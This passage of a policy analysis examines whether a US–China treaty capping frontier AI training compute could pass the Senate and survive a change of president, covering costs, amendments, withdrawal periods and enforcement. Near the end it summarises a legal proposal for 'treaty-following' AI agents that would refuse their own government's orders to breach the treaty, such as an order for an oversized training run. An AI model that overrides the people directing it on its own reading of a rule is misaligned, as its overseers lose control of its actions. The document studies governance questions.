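The United States would still give up more than China under equal limits, because it is ahead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at around seven months. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. A resolution introduced in the U.S. Senate in November 2025 called American primacy in AI a "national imperative", and many senators would see an equal cap as giving it up. Before a 2026 summit with Xi, Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, warned that the United States "cannot give away the store in negotiations" (Office of Sen. Coons,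 2026). Supporters of a cap could reply that American companies would keep the stronger models they had already trained, while China could not lawfully train new ones to match them.

Byrd might have worried more about countries outside the agreement than about China. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose denying AI chips to non-members and pressing them to join. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly, although any country could join that treaty and keep most of its industry.

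The condition on economic harm would be much harder to meet. The draft acknowledges that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up useful AI. Chip makers, data centre builders, AI developers and their shareholders would bear most of the direct cost, and they would lobby hard. Lawfare reported that negotiators dropped the Banks–Warren provision on chip sales from the 2025 defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. A ban on large training runs would threaten far more of Nvidia's sales than that provision did.

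The cap might benefit some developers. A company that had already trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP could keep selling it, and no newcomer could lawfully train a rival on the same scale. Chemical companies that held patents on substitutes supported the limits on HFCs for a similar reason. But those companies expected to sell more under the limits, while AI companies have raised money by promising better models. Most of the AI industry would probably oppose the agreement.

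Whether senators consider the economic harm "serious" depends on what they compare it with. Those who think unrestricted AI might kill everyone will accept far more lost growth than those who think that risk is imaginary. Byrd and Hagel also asked for an analysis of costs, so it would help Trump to have one ready before he signed.

### Taking effect and tightening the limits

Neither the MIRI draft nor an earlier version of it, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has an article on entry into force. Both count deadlines from the date the treaty takes effect without specifying the conditions for that to happen. The Montreal Protocol's threshold for entry into force made American approval almost indispensable, which gave senators a reason to hurry. The obvious rule for an AI agreement is that it takes effect once both the United States and China have ratified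 it. That would protect American companies from being bound alone, but developers could go on training larger models while the Senate waited.

Governments would also need to tighten the limits often. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years after a signing in 2027, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP what had taken nine times as much at signing. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend, but nobody knows how well they would work.

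The MIRI draft would allow faster changes than the Montreal Protocol, whose adjustments take six months to bind members. In an emergency, the director-general of a new technical body could change a ceiling immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and either government could veto the change.

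The Senate could probably accept MIRI's draft without demanding a vote on each change. In 1988 it consented to the Montreal Protocol, which allowed adjustments to ozone controls without guaranteeing the United States a veto, and MIRI's draft does guarantee one. The earlier version would be much harder to get through the Senate because a council of 15 countries would decide by majority, so the United States could lose a vote on how its own companies trained their models.

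Congress would have to write later changes into domestic law, as it did for ozone adjustments. Otherwise American courts might follow the 2006 ruling on methyl bromide and treat a new ceiling as a political promise. The judges in that case worried about international bodies making law, and that worry would be greater for the emergency changes, because an international official could impose them before the American government had agreed. Congress could avoid the problem by giving a US agency the power to adopt each change.

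Amendments are a bigger difficulty. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could rewrite the main text by consensus, and the change would take effect at once. The president's representative and China's could therefore agree on entirely new duties without going back to the Senate. The Senate has voted on all five amendments to the Montreal Protocol, and senators would almost certainly attach a condition requiring a vote on amendments to an AI agreement too. An earlier version of the draft requires every member to approve an amendment, but when the council recommends the change, it counts 90 days of silence as approval. The Senate has taken at least about a year to consent to each ozone amendment after its adoption, so a president would have to object to give senators time to vote.

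A veto also does more damage in an AI agreement than in the Montreal Protocol, whose existing limits keep working if the parties fail to agree on an adjustment. An AI agreement gets weaker each year if the United States and China fail to agree on a lower ceiling while training methods improve.

### Is a year's notice long or short?

Both MIRI versions let a country leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The ABM Treaty had the same test, and George W. Bush satisfied it by citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. The notice period therefore matters more than the required reason.

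Finke proposes four months' notice for a similar limit on computing power. If the agreement took effect on 1 January 2028 and the new president wanted to leave on inauguration day, the possible rules would produce these dates:

| Exit rule | Earliest notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|
| Four months (Finke) | 20 January 2029 | 20 May 2029 |
| Six months (ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties) | 20 January 2029 | 20 July 2029 |
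| Twelve months (MIRI) | 20 January 2029 | 20 January 2030 |
| Three-year bar and one year's notice (Paris Agreement) | 1 January 2031 | 1 January 2032 |

A year matters more for AI than for emissions. One country's emissions in a single year hardly change the climate, but on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in under three hours and 100 times that in about 12 days. A president who feared losing an AI race might not wait a year to start.

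Finke chose a withdrawal period of four months because a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to catch up with its members. Builders have completed a leading data centre in about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement within that time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

MIRI wants the longer period so that the departing country has 12 months to place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the council, or make them permanently unusable, as it would be required to do. Other members could still take "protective actions" against it afterwards, including cyberattacks and military strikes. This would make leaving much harder than any climate treaty does, but it would also give senators a strong reason to vote no. The United States would be promising to surrender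 much of its AI industry if it ever left, with China approving the arrangements. The Senate would probably remove the clause, and the 12 months would then serve mainly as a warning.

A Paris-style bar on early withdrawal would do most to keep the agreement in force through the next presidency, but a country that feared a sudden advance abroad might refuse to join. Finke's other idea is a fixed five-year term. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and if members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If the term began in January 2028, the president elected in 2028 would decide whether to renew, though supporters would know the date of the decision in advance.

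### Whether any legal form would hold

A president determined to end the limits could give notice of withdrawal, stop enforcing the statute, or both. In climate law, presidents have left agreements of every legal form except those whose limits Congress had enacted. A statute would help with AI too, but mainly by delaying the end of the limits. A lawsuit takes months at least, and a company could finish a forbidden training run before a judge ruled. No later president can undo the training once someone has copied the model.

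Congress could make the cap harder to leave unenforced by letting states and rival companies sue anyone who broke it. The Clean Air Act allows citizens to sue polluters, and a developer obeying the cap would have a strong interest in stopping a competitor that wasn't. Companies that relied on one president's promise not to prosecute would also be taking a risk, because the next president might enforce the law. None of this would stop the government from training a model itself.

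Fear and inspections protect an agreement better together than either does alone. Sceptics of law can argue that agreements on dangerous weapons last because each side fears what would happen without them. Finke partly agrees, arguing that governments accepted nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Scher and colleagues likewise expect political will for their agreement only if leaders come to understand the risks. But leaders do not pass their fears on to their successors. Trump dismissed such fears in 2026, and the president who takes office in 2029 may be more or less worried than whoever signed the agreement. Fear can also break an agreement if one side suspects the other of cheating and decides to move first. Inspections give a frightened government some evidence to check before it acts.

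China also has political risks, and they are harder to see. The Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in 2027, and Xi will be 75 when the new American president takes office. If a Chinese leader changed policy, there would be no opposition party, free press or independent court able to expose it. The United States would probably leave an agreement publicly and after an election, whereas China could stay in and quietly stop complying. Long notice periods would not protect against that, but inspectors, satellite images and whistleblowers might, and the MIRI draft relies on all three.

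Technology might bind governments more tightly than law can. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. A new president could not remove such controls with a letter. But the draft cites an estimate that the ideal versions are probably two to five years away, so work begun in 2027 might not finish before January 2029. Many senators would also refuse to give China a switch for American data centres.

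*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes building the commitment into AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). A treaty-following agent would obey its government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. It would refuse, for example, a president's order to organise a training run above the ceiling. The article argues that this could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring and stop governments from using agents to exploit loopholes. It accepts that technical, legal and political problems remain, including how an agent should interpret an ambiguous treaty.

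The idea works less well for a limit on training than for, say, a ban on cyberattacks, because the article covers only agents that governments deploy, and companies do most of the training. A president could also order officials to use a different agent, or to retrain the old one without the restriction. Inspectors would therefore still have to check which systems each government was running, and Washington and Beijing would have to let them in.
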